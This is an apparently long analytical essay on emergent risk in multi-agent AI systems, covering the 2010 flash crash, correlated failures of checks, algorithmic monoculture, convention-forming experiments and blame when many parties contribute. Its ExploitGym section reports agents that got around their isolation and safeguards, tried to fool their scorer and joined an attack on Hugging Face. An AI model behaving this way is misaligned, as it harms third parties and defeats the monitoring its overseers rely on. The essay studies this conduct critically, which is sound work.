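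If Sarao caused the crash, it was mostly misuse rather than emergent risk. His orders alone made up 20 to 29 per cent of the sell side of the order book. Hedgeweek reports the court's finding that his program changed its orders more than 81,000 times that day but traded only 81 contracts.

The regulators' first report could not have settled whether spoofing played a part. James Moser, the CFTC's acting chief economist in 2010, told Treasury & Risk (2015) that investigators had the whole order book but did not think to look for spoofing. Kirilenko and colleagues could not have detected it, because their data covered only completed trades.

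Aldrich, Grundfest (a former SEC commissioner) and Laughlin (2016) examined the day's trading by the millisecond in *The Flash Crash*. Fortune (2016) reported that their study claimed to be the first to do so. They concluded that market conditions and a large sale, carried out in a particularly disruptive way, had caused the crash. FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010* quotes them as saying it was "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash or that he could have foreseen it.

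The timing supports those who doubt that Sarao caused the crash. His program withdrew its orders at 2:40, a minute before the steep part of the fall began, though their effect on other traders could have lasted longer. He also admitted to manipulating prices on several other days, when the market did not crash. His admission is weaker evidence than it seems, because he made it as part of a settlement and admitted only to contributing to the crash.

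But the same argument applies to the mutual fund company, whose earlier large sale did not cause a crash either. Other researchers have proposed further causes, such as a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps the E-mini in line with shares. The crash probably needed a nervous market, a fast seller whose program ignored price, and middlemen who could hold very little. Sarao made the order book worse for part of the afternoon. Asking which of these was *the* cause assumes that one would have been enough alone, and nobody has shown that.

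### Errors in chains of language-model agents

The programs of 2010 followed fixed rules. Agents built on language models exchange text, and errors in that text can be as fluent as correct statements.

Measuring whether errors spread requires a baseline, because a long chain of steps fails more often than a single step even when no error causes another. If ten steps each succeed 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors and no step correcting another's, the whole chain succeeds about 60 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power 10). A chain that succeeds less often than this has errors that cause further errors, while one that succeeds more often is correcting some of them.

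In a small experiment, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, each time working from the previous version. The share of factual questions about the original that could be answered from the text fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. A steady loss of about 6 per cent of the remaining facts per rewrite is enough to explain this fall. Some facts may also have been left out to suit the style, for example in a humorous version. Lost facts could not be recovered because no rewrite after the first used the original. Chains that pass along the full original, which Reid and colleagues found companies using, are less vulnerable to this problem.

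A better test is to plant an error and compare the team's performance with and without it. Huang and colleagues did this in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025), using tasks such as coding, mathematics and translation. Performance fell by 5.5 per cent when one agent directed two others who could also talk to each other. It fell by 10.5 and 23.7 per cent in the other two arrangements, a straight line of agents and a group of equals. The faulty agents were similar in each case, so the difference came from how the team was arranged. However, planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than the errors agents make on their own, and the experiment cannot measure how often agents make them.

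*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Yubin Kim and colleagues, compared four kinds of agent team with a single-agent baseline across 180 configurations. The paper reports that errors multiplied 17.2 times when agents worked separately and their answers were combined at the end, and 4.4 times when a central coordinator was used. These multipliers warrant caution. A failure rate can rise 17-fold only if it starts below 6 per cent, so they depend heavily on what counts as an error. It is also odd to call the first result propagation, because the separate agents sent each other nothing and instead lacked anyone to check their work.

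The task scores are easier to interpret. On financial analysis, which agents can divide into parts, a team with a coordinator scored about 81 per cent higher than a single agent. But on tasks in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 per cent lower than a single agent. The insurer's process also has dependent steps, since the assessment agent can do little with a bad record.

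### Three checks that share a cause

The usual defence against a cascade is to add checks. Suppose the insurer has three, and each misses 5 per cent of wrong recommendations. If their misses are independent, the probability that all three miss the same error is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125 per cent, so about 12 in every 100,000 wrong recommendations would get through.

Now suppose that 30 per cent of each check's misses come from a cause that affects all three at once, such as a policy clause that every model misreads in the same way. That cause alone makes them miss together 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 per cent of the time. The remaining misses, 3.5 per cent for each check, are independent and rarely coincide, so they add only about 0.004 percentage points. The total is about 1,504 errors in 100,000, 120 times as many as before. Each check still misses exactly 5 per cent, so testing them one at a time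 would show no difference.

| Number of checks | All miss, if independent | All miss, if 30 per cent of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.62% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.504% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 1.500% |

When checks share a cause of failure, a fourth check adds almost no protection, and neither would a hundredth. Reducing the shared part from 30 to 10 per cent would lower the combined failure rate for three checks to about 0.51 per cent. Engineers have used this calculation, called the beta-factor model, for nuclear plant safety systems since the 1970s. Its weak point here is the 30 per cent figure, which is an assumption. Real causes also tend to be only partly shared. A confusing invoice, for example, may cause two checks out of three to fail, and may mislead a person as well as an agent.

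Checks bought from different suppliers can still fail together. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of the same program, and ran a million tests on each. Most versions were very reliable, but several failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs were hard to handle correctly, and students working separately made mistakes on the same ones.

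### A better algorithm and a worse result

Sharing a component can do harm even when nothing breaks. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan borrow the term "monoculture" from farming, where one disease can kill a field of identical plants. They model firms that choose between judging job applicants themselves and using the same algorithm as their rivals. They prove that every firm may have good reason to adopt an algorithm more accurate than its own judgment, and that the firms may together hire worse people as a result.

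A small example with invented numbers shows how. Two firms each hire one of three applicants, who are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first, and each firm takes the applicant it ranks highest among those left. Each firm's own evaluator makes mistakes independently of the other's. Each pair of applicants in the wrong order makes an evaluator's ranking half as likely, so an evaluator puts the best applicant first 57.1 per cent of the time. The algorithm is slightly more accurate: each wrong pair makes its ranking 0.465 times as likely, so it puts the best applicant first 59.5 per cent of the time. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

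| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 6.21 | 6.15 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.36 | 6.17 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both use it. Each ends up with 6.17, when they could have had 6.21 if neither had used it. They do worse because the firm that chooses second no longer judges the applicants independently. If the algorithm wrongly ranks the best applicant last, both firms pass her over, which happens 12.9 per cent of the time. With separate evaluators, the second firm often corrects the first one's mistake, and she goes unhired 11.6 per cent of the time.

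The loss in this example is less than 1 per cent, and the trap exists only within a narrow range of accuracy. If the algorithm put the best applicant first more than about 60.5 per cent of the time, the firms would have a better combined result if both used it, because the gain in accuracy would outweigh the loss of a second opinion. If it did so less than about 59.3 per cent of the time, a firm whose rival used the algorithm would do better to keep its own evaluator. The theorem proves that such a trap can exist, but not that it is common or large.

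Later theoretical results are also mixed. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024), Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg extended the analysis to markets with many employers and applicants. When errors are well-behaved, employers who share an algorithm hire weaker applicants overall, but more applicants get their first-choice job.

### How often models make the same mistake

Whether these calculations matter in practice depends on how similar the models are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models on two public sets of test questions and a task of screening job applications. On one of the sets, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time on a question with four options. Models from the same company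 or with the same architecture made more similar errors. More worryingly, the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Shashwat Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Two accurate models will often agree because both are usually right, so the researchers designed a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. By that measure too, mistakes became more similar as models improved. A model used as a judge also gave higher marks to models that resembled it. An insurer that used one model to grade another could therefore get a flattering result for reasons unrelated to quality.

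Neither finding gives the 30 per cent used in the calculation above. The 60 per cent figure covers only cases in which both models were wrong. A designer of checks needs to know how often the second model errs when the first has erred, and whether the second error lets the mistake through. If two checks give different wrong answers, the disagreement can trigger a human review of the claim.

Some of the similarity among the best models may also come from errors in the tests. Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6.5 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test, contain errors, including wrong answers in the key. When the key is wrong, every model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and such cases would make up a larger share of the apparent mistakes of better models. Test errors probably do not account for the whole pattern, because they do not explain why a judge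 would prefer models like itself. The tested models are also well over a year old, and the companies have replaced nearly all of them. An insurer would learn more by running a few hundred of its own past claims through the models it plans to combine and counting how often they fail together.

### Whether correlated failure is emergent

Correlated failure fits only half of the definition of emergent risk. Examining each component alone does not reveal the harm, since three checks that each miss 5 per cent of errors may jointly miss 0.0125 per cent if their failures are independent or 1.5 per cent if they are correlated. But the harm does not arise from interaction, because the checks would still miss the same errors if an engineer cut every link between them. Correlated failure is therefore not emergent by the definition that Darius and colleagues use, which requires behaviour to arise through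 the components' interaction.

Some facts about a group can be explained without a theory of interaction. The average height of a school class is one example, and the joint figure is another. The shared cause lies inside each component, and a tester who knew about the confusing clause could find the error by giving the clause to any one of them. There is some reason to call the joint figure emergent, because people usually use that word for facts about a group and not about any member, but by that definition the average height of a class would be emergent too.

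Whether the failure counts as emergent matters more to the insurer's testers than to its customers. If it is not emergent, the testers do not need to simulate the whole process. They can give each component the same cases and compare the results case by case, rather than comparing only the totals as they normally would.

A correlated failure can still set off an emergent one. Suppose the fifty insurers' shared agent begins to refuse valid claims after a storm. Those refusals all come from one fault. But if the customers' agents all refile and appeal at once, the reviewers have less time for other claims and make new mistakes on them, and those mistakes come from interaction. The trading firms' simultaneous pauses in 2010 had a similar effect because they left fewer buyers for everyone else.

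### The case for uniformity

Sharing components also has advantages for an industry. Fifty insurers that rent one agent can together pay for far more testing than any of them could afford for an agent of its own. When a fault appears at one insurer, the other forty-nine get a warning, and one correction fixes the fault for all of them. Customers with the same damage and the same policy wording are more likely to get the same answer. Agents that differ can also be incompatible, like the two driving models that had learned opposite rules for emergency vehicles.

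Suppose the shared agent has a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in a given year, while fifty separately built agents, which are tested less, have a 3 per cent chance each. On average, 0.5 insurers fail per year with the shared agent (0.01 × 50) and 1.5 with separate agents (0.03 × 50). If harm is proportional to the number of insurers that fail, sharing does a third as much harm on average. But when the shared agent fails, all fifty insurers fail at once. Sharing is therefore worse if fifty simultaneous failures do more than 150 times as much harm as one, that is, if each failure is more than three times as bad as it would be alone. That could easily be true after a storm, when customers cannot turn to another insurer and there are too few people to handle claims by hand, but it is unlikely for a spelling mistake in a letter.

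The damage from a fault can also last long after the fault is corrected. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then the affected machines could not start normally, and staff had to repair many one at a time, which took days. Similarly, an insurer whose AI agent had wrongly refused 10,000 claims could install a corrected version in minutes, but someone would still have to find and reopen the claims.

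The argument for uniformity is strongest for components that do the same work side by side, and much weaker for a component and the one that checks it. Fifty insurers can reasonably share an assessment agent that the supplier has tested well. Using the same model to audit the agent's decisions would save them some money, but it would defeat most of the audit's purpose, which is to catch errors the agent misses.

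## Groups of agents that do what no member can

Agents that communicate may do things that none of them could do separately. A developer could therefore test one agent for a dangerous ability, find nothing, and still release a model whose copies have that ability when they work together. This risk differs from that of a fault shared by many agents. Fifty agents with the same fault can do fifty times as much damage as one, but each does only what a single agent could do.

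### Capability, norm and agency

A collective capability is something a group of agents can do that no member can do alone, as when two people carry a sofa that neither could lift. Doing the same work faster does not count. Ten of the insurer's reviewers can close 800 claims in a day, but one reviewer could close them in ten days.

When success depends partly on chance, the effect of making more attempts can be mistaken for a collective capability. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of finding a certain error in a program. If 700 copies search independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.99^700, or about 99.9 per cent. To show a collective capability, a researcher has to compare the connected group with the same number of unconnected agents, and with one agent given the whole group's time and budget.

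A collective norm is a way of behaving that members follow because they expect the others to follow it. If fifty copies of a model all begin letters with "Dear customer", they may only share a habit. It would suggest a norm if the agents had no such preference before they interacted, or if similar groups settled on different greetings.

Group agency is the stronger claim that a group has aims and judgements of its own and acts on them. A group can have new abilities without having its own aims. For example, two people may be able to carry a sofa that neither could carry alone, but this doesn't make the pair a separate agent. To support a claim of group agency, an observer would have to show that treating the group as one agent explains behaviour that the members' own aims do not.

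In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci and colleagues set further conditions for explaining any collective behaviour. The proposed rules of interaction should be able to produce the pattern and identify the process behind it, and evidence from real use should support that explanation. Laboratory experiments can meet the first two conditions, but they rarely show whether the same thing happens elsewhere.

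### Agents that agree on a letter

The best-known experiment on norms is in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), published in *Science Advances* in 2025. A typical group had 24 copies of one language model. At each step, the program picked two copies at random, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each copy saw only its own last five interactions, and its instructions did not mention a group.

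Groups of agents settled on a single letter with all four models tested, although nothing rewarded them for reaching a common choice. With three of the models, they did so by about the fifteenth round. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

Over many runs, some letters won far more often than others, which would be unlikely if all were equally attractive. This was partly because single agents already had preferences. When they could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly picked A, and so did the groups. But groups also developed a bias when single agents seemed to have none. In a version with only Q and M, agents running Meta's Llama 3.1 model chose M 50.8 per cent of the time on their first move, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third move they chose M 56.3 per cent of the time, and groups tended to end up on M.

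Ashery and colleagues traced this to how agents reacted to their memories. An agent that had failed twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, chose M next 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. If the agent had treated the letters alike, the two figures would have been the same.

The bias was therefore present in the single agent, but it did not show while the agent's memory was empty. A tester could have found it by giving one agent the right invented history. Finding that history is hard because ten letters and five remembered interactions allow 100^5, or ten billion, possible histories. Running a group is a practical way to learn which ones matter. The experiment therefore supports testing groups, but it is weaker evidence that the group had a property unrelated to its members.

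The researchers also tried to overturn an established convention by adding agents that always used the other letter. Earlier experiments with people had found a tipping point at about 25 per cent of the group. With language models, the share needed ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. The lowest figure came from a group of 48 agents, where 2 per cent is a single agent. Llama 3.1 groups that started on their weaker letter switched without any added agents. A convention that one agent can overturn is a security problem, because an attacker may need to control only that agent.

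These groups mixed freely, whereas agents in a company usually deal with the same few partners. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran a similar game 432 times with 16 agents, each connected to three fixed neighbours. Only a minority of runs reached one shared letter in the early rounds. In the more clustered networks, agents that remembered ten interactions eventually matched their neighbours 89 per cent of the time, but the group remained split between several letters. A tester who checked only whether pairs agreed would have missed the split.

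A simple rule predicted individual choices well. The agents tended to choose the letter with the highest expected score, which is 100b − 50(1 − b), where b is the share of remembered interactions in which partners chose that letter. The agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, but two models from other companies made the same choice in about 95 per cent of 240 sampled situations. The rule explains each agent's moves, but whether the group agrees also depends on the network. Changing the network while keeping the agents fixed changed the result, so the fragmentation passes the interaction test.

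### Safety instructions in different languages

A group's norm about how to treat its members may be harmful. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reports 1,584 simulations of groups of agents, in which some agents received extra instructions to behave safely. In groups of ten working in English, increasing the share of instructed agents lowered an index of harmful group behaviour by a Hedges' g of 1.84, a very large effect. In Japanese, the same change raised the index by 0.77. Fukui calls this reversal "alignment backfire".

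Across 16 languages, the instructions reduced harmful group behaviour in eight and had no effect or made it worse in the other eight. In a check with three model families, the instructions reduced harmful behaviour in English for all three, but whether they increased it in Japanese depended on the model. A company that tests a group of agents only in English therefore has little reason to assume that the result will hold in other languages.

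The claim that the group caused the harm is less certain. Adding instructions changes the agents, not the links between them, so the comparison cannot show whether an instructed agent working alone in Japanese would behave just as badly. The index also combines several kinds of behaviour into one number, and Fukui, a psychiatrist, interprets it through an analogy with the treatment of sex offenders. Other researchers should repeat the study with simpler measures before anyone relies on the size of the effects.

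### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym, in which an AI agent tries to break into software through a specified weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending to keep them isolated from one another, and gave some of them enough budget to run for days. About 1,200 agents got around the isolation and other safeguards and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

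*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They read the agents' written reasoning, so when they say agents "believed" something, they mean that this reasoning treated it as true.

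Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved as intended, and they looked for a way to fool the program that would score them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Cotra compared them to students who steal an answer key and then hunt for the surveillance footage, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*.

One agent started the main board on the evening of 8 July by asking for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The next morning, the first agent handed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which began assigning work to others. While active, this coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on. Investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator.

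Agents on the board also developed norms. One agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent seems to have had the same idea independently, and others copied it. Agents marked shared resources with words such as HOLD and VETO. When one agent wanted to replace a missing file that belonged to another, it announced a countdown and waited for objections, and the owner later thanked it. Another agent allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came.

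Agents invented the mailbox twice, separately, which suggests that some of this order came from what every copy had learned about office work and software. Agents also learned practices from each other. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and a later set of agents picked up the practice from what the earlier ones had left on the board.

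### What the group achieved

The clearest example of a collective capability is learning about scoring. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it cannot see what happens to that answer. Some agents near the end of their budgets risked failing their own tasks to leave information for the others. A lone agent could not have learned about scoring in time to use it, however large its budget.

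Wijk and colleagues think that even very long-lived single agents probably could not have matched several of the group's other results, but they would need more experiments to be sure. The agents were also looking for a general way to fool the scorer, but had not found one by 13 July, when the period examined ended. The investigators could not tell how much of the coordination had helped and how much had been a distraction.

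Much of the effort was also unnecessary. The agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they got their answers. OpenAI's version apparently had no such check, so an answer they had worked out within hours would have passed. More than a thousand agents did not correct this mistake. Nearly all were copies of one model and, as with the insurer's three checks, adding copies gave little protection against a shared error.

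### What people had arranged

People had created several of the conditions for the incident. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be broken into through the specified weakness, a flaw they had not intended. The agents shared a repository of software packages that, as the investigators understand it, was not designed to stop its users from communicating. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally restrict hacking by one of the two models involved.

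There had been warnings. Agents had used similar boards during training since May, and their heavy use of the repository caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI began a security investigation the next day, paused some tests, fixed the weakness it had found and installed a fresh copy of the repository, which erased the old messages. It approved a restart on 7 July, but the agents still shared a repository, and by the next day they were communicating again. Monitoring each agent separately would have made the pattern hard to see, because a request for help looks harmless unless the hundreds of replies from other agents are also visible.

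The investigation has considerable limits. The team spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. They say the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions. They could not run the main model themselves. They relied on AI agents to read the roughly 1,300 transcripts, which were often millions of words or word fragments long. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack.

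Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the model had lied to them but could not rule it out. They also warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, which matters for any claim about a collective capability. The message counts and the number of participants are probably more reliable than the accounts of what the agents accomplished together.

### One agent's habits or a group's

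About 95 per cent of the participants were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. According to one researcher, training had taught the agents to cooperate with other agents in some situations. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. Agents with impossible tasks were already trying to cheat before they found the board, so a developer could have discovered this tendency by giving one copy an impossible task and watching it.

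For that reason, the incident is only partly a case of emergent risk. But the single-agent explanation doesn't account for the scale of the attack. On 11 July, after one agent had reported a breakthrough, the share of agents on the board that had taken part rose from about 20 to over 90 per cent. Without the board, one of the tens of thousands of agents might still have reached Hugging Face by luck, like one of the 700 separate searchers, but it is unlikely that hundreds of others would have turned to the same target within hours.

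Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at once, and the attack then died down. This is only weak evidence that the coordinators were essential, because many ordinary participants stopped too and the attack had produced little that helped with the scorer.

A better test would run the same agents with the same total budget and no means of communication. Outside researchers are unlikely to be able to run this test because OpenAI has deactivated the main model and restricted access to it. The most plausible reading of the existing evidence is that the agents' individual tendencies explain why they acted as they did, and that communication accounts for the scale and at least some of the results.

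### Moltbook and the people behind it

OpenAI's transcripts show what the agents did and which other agents prompted them. Outside a laboratory, observers often cannot tell whether an agent or a person is acting. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, became famous because its agents seemed to discuss their consciousness, start a religion about crustaceans and declare hostility to humanity.

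In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) examined 226,938 posts from Moltbook's first two weeks. People could prompt their agents to post, and a security flaw let outsiders post as any agent. The software behind most agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so Li used irregular posting as a sign of human involvement. Li measured irregularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap.

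Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classified 15.3 per cent as autonomous (below 0.5), 54.8 per cent as influenced by people (above 1.0), and the rest as unclear. None of six widely reported phenomena began with a clearly autonomous account. The phrase "my human", for example, came from the platform's suggestions to agents.

The measure probably undercounts autonomous agents. An agent that wakes every four hours and decides at random whether to post has a coefficient of √(1 − p), where p is its chance of posting, so it would count as autonomous only if it posted on more than three-quarters of its wake-ups. The platform also shut down for 44 hours during the study. If the calculation included the shutdown, it would have misclassified some perfectly regular agents as human-influenced, because an agent with twenty gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours has a coefficient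 of about 1.4.

Li uses the shutdown as the main check on the method, because people had to reconnect their agents afterwards. But the paper gives two conflicting descriptions of the restart. In one, human-influenced accounts returned first, and in the other, regular agents resumed before their owners did. The evidence on origins is also thin, since Li could use timing to classify only four of the six first posters. If 15.3 per cent of accounts are autonomous, a random sample of four would contain no autonomous accounts about half the time.

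The study gives good reason to doubt that Moltbook's agents invented a religion on their own, but it doesn't establish how much of the activity people directed. Other evidence, which doesn't rely on timing, supports the same doubt. When one agent commented on another's post, the second reciprocated in only about 1 per cent of cases, compared with 20 to 30 per cent in human networks. Li, Li and Zhou (*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, 2026) found that Moltbook's agents barely adapted to one another and formed no stable consensus.

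Moltbook had many times more agents than OpenAI's message board but was much less organised. One likely reason is that the agents at OpenAI had similar problems and could use each other's results, whereas a Moltbook agent gained little from reading a reply. The convention experiments also rewarded agents for matching their partners. Contact among many agents is apparently not enough to produce a collective capability or a shared norm.

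### Whether the group is itself an agent

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents in their own right. They define an agent as something that represents how the world is, has goals, and acts on both. A company can meet this definition if its procedures keep its judgements reasonably consistent over time. Simple voting isn't enough to ensure that consistency. Suppose three of the insurer's agents must decide whether to pay a claim, which is valid only if the damage was sudden and the policy was in force.

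| | Was the damage sudden? | Was the policy in force? | Should the insurer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions for payment and rejects payment. The insurer can avoid this contradiction by having the agents vote only on the conditions, then applying the policy to the results. It then pays a claim that two of the three agents would have refused. List and Pettit proved a general version of this problem and conclude that a group cannot always adopt the majority view on every question and remain consistent.

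OpenAI's message board had some features of a group agent. It had a shared record, and its work continued when one coordinator handed over to another. Some members accepted risks to their own tasks to help the others, but a trained tendency to help other agents would also explain this. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment withdrew its own attempt because the danger to its task was too great. The board had rules for avoiding collisions, such as HOLD and VETO, but no settled way to reach a common judgement. It seems closer to a crowd with a shared interest and some capable organisers than to a company. The case for calling Moltbook a group agent is weaker still.

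If a group of AI agents did become an agent in its own right, a developer could not learn its aims by questioning the members one at a time, and replacing some of them might change nothing. Such a group would not automatically be to blame for what it does. List and Pettit hold that a group is responsible only if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options, and controls which one it takes. They also hold that a group's responsibility does not cancel that of the people who act within it or set it up.

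In the hypothetical insurer, the most likely group agent is the insurer itself. It has goals, keeps records and can change its procedures after a mistake, and its AI agents are part of how it makes decisions. A court can also order the insurer to pay, whereas such an order would achieve little against a message board whose member agents have stopped running.

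## Whether many contributors leave no one responsible

If nobody can sensibly blame a loose collection of AI agents, blame for the harm they do has to fall on the people who built, deployed or supervised them. Some philosophers doubt that it can. Their argument, pieced together from several writers, runs as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if he or she helped to cause it, could have foreseen it and had enough control to avoid it.
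2. When a harm emerges from the interaction of many components, no one person meets all three conditions.
3. So nobody deserves blame for such a harm.
4. It is a moral loss when a serious harm leaves nobody to blame.

If these conditions for blame are correct and no one meets them, then nobody is to blame. Some philosophers accept this gap in blame but deny that it is a loss.

### From many hands to learning machines

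In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson used the term "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for a result to which many people contributed. He was writing about government, where a decision passes through many offices. Blaming whoever is at the top ignores how little that person may have known, while blaming everyone equally treats an official who objected to a policy the same as one who pushed it through. Thompson thought officials could still be held responsible individually, based on what each did and knew.

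Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to computing in 1996. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to at least six patients between 1985 and 1987. Many people at several organisations had designed, tested, sold and operated it. She also described three other obstacles to accountability: people accept software faults as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it. People could change these habits even if just as many contributors were involved.

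In 2004 Andreas Matthias gave a different reason for doubt that could apply even to a machine with a single maker. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) summarizes his argument. Blame requires knowledge and control, but nobody can predict what a machine will do if it keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Society must therefore either give up such machines or accept harms for which no person is responsible. Matthias called such a case a responsibility gap.

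Both problems can arise in the same system. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) points out that even one AI agent's action can have many sources: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the text the model generates, and the outputs of tools and other agents. Neither the developer nor the user, who asked for something else, can foresee the action. It is hard to say who caused a harm or could have stopped it because there are so many contributors, and hard to say who could have foreseen it because the system learns.

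### Four gaps, only one of them about blame

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that writers on this subject often don't say which kind of responsibility is missing, and they distinguish four gaps. The examples in the table are invented, and most are set in the insurer's claims process.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who fairly deserves blame | The process refuses a valid claim, and everyone involved has a good excuse |
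| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to one another | The reviewer cannot tell a customer why the agent recommended a refusal |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain a decision to a forum able to judge it | A state agency uses the same agent for flood relief, and the supplier keeps its workings secret |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to meet it | The supplier's engineers think only about speed and regard refused customers as the insurer's concern |

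The philosophical argument concerns only culpability. Even if it succeeds, the insurer can still train its reviewer, and the agency can refuse to buy a system that nobody will explain. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also note that bureaucracies and companies produced gaps in culpability long before machine learning. They mention private contractors in some US states who could not or would not explain failures in the digital systems they had supplied for allocating welfare benefits. In such cases, someone may know the reason for a decision but have no duty to disclose it.

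For *Many hands make many fingers to point*, Slota, Fleischmann and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 people from AI research, law and policy, who described similar obstacles. They said that spreading design, deployment and regulation across many parties makes it harder to build accountable systems, and that users without technical knowledge lose the ability to contest a result. The interviews are evidence of how these people see the problem, but not of how often a harm leaves nobody to answer for it.

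### Five offices and one unpaid claim

The causal premise is the easiest to test, because it fails in a simple numerical example. Suppose the insurer has five regional offices that share one team of reviewers, and the team can absorb 50 more claims a day. On the same day, each office separately decides to be more cautious and lowers its limit for automatic payment, which sends the reviewers 20 more claims a day. The team now receives 100 more claims a day, so the queue grows. A rule written years earlier closes any claim that has waited 30 days without a review, and it closes a family's valid claim for a damaged roof.

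The usual test for a cause is whether the harm would have happened without it. Here the harm would still have happened if any one office had kept its old limit, because the other four would still have sent 80 extra claims. By this test, no office's decision was a cause. Yet if all five had kept their old limits, the insurer would have paid the family.

Lawyers and philosophers have a better test for such cases, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed in the 1980s from earlier work by Hart and Honoré. Under this test, an action is a cause of a harm if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). Offices A, B and C together send 60 extra claims, which is enough to overload the team. Without A, the other two send only 40, which is not enough. Office A is therefore a necessary part of a set sufficient for the harm. The same reasoning applies to every other office, so each of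 the five was a cause, even though the other four would have overloaded the team without it.

The NESS test gives only a yes-or-no result. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018; first appeared in 2003) uses a closely related idea to measure degrees of responsibility. A person's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person's action alone. In an 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch before one vote decided the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of 1.

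Office A would be decisive only if two of the other four kept their old limits. There would then be 60 extra claims with A and 40 without it. So k is 2, and A's degree of responsibility is 1/(2 + 1), or one third. The table gives the same calculation for cases where only three or four offices lower their limits.

| Offices that lower their limits | Extra claims a day | k for each of them | Degree of responsibility | Equal share of a fixed total |
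|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 80 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 100 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/5 |

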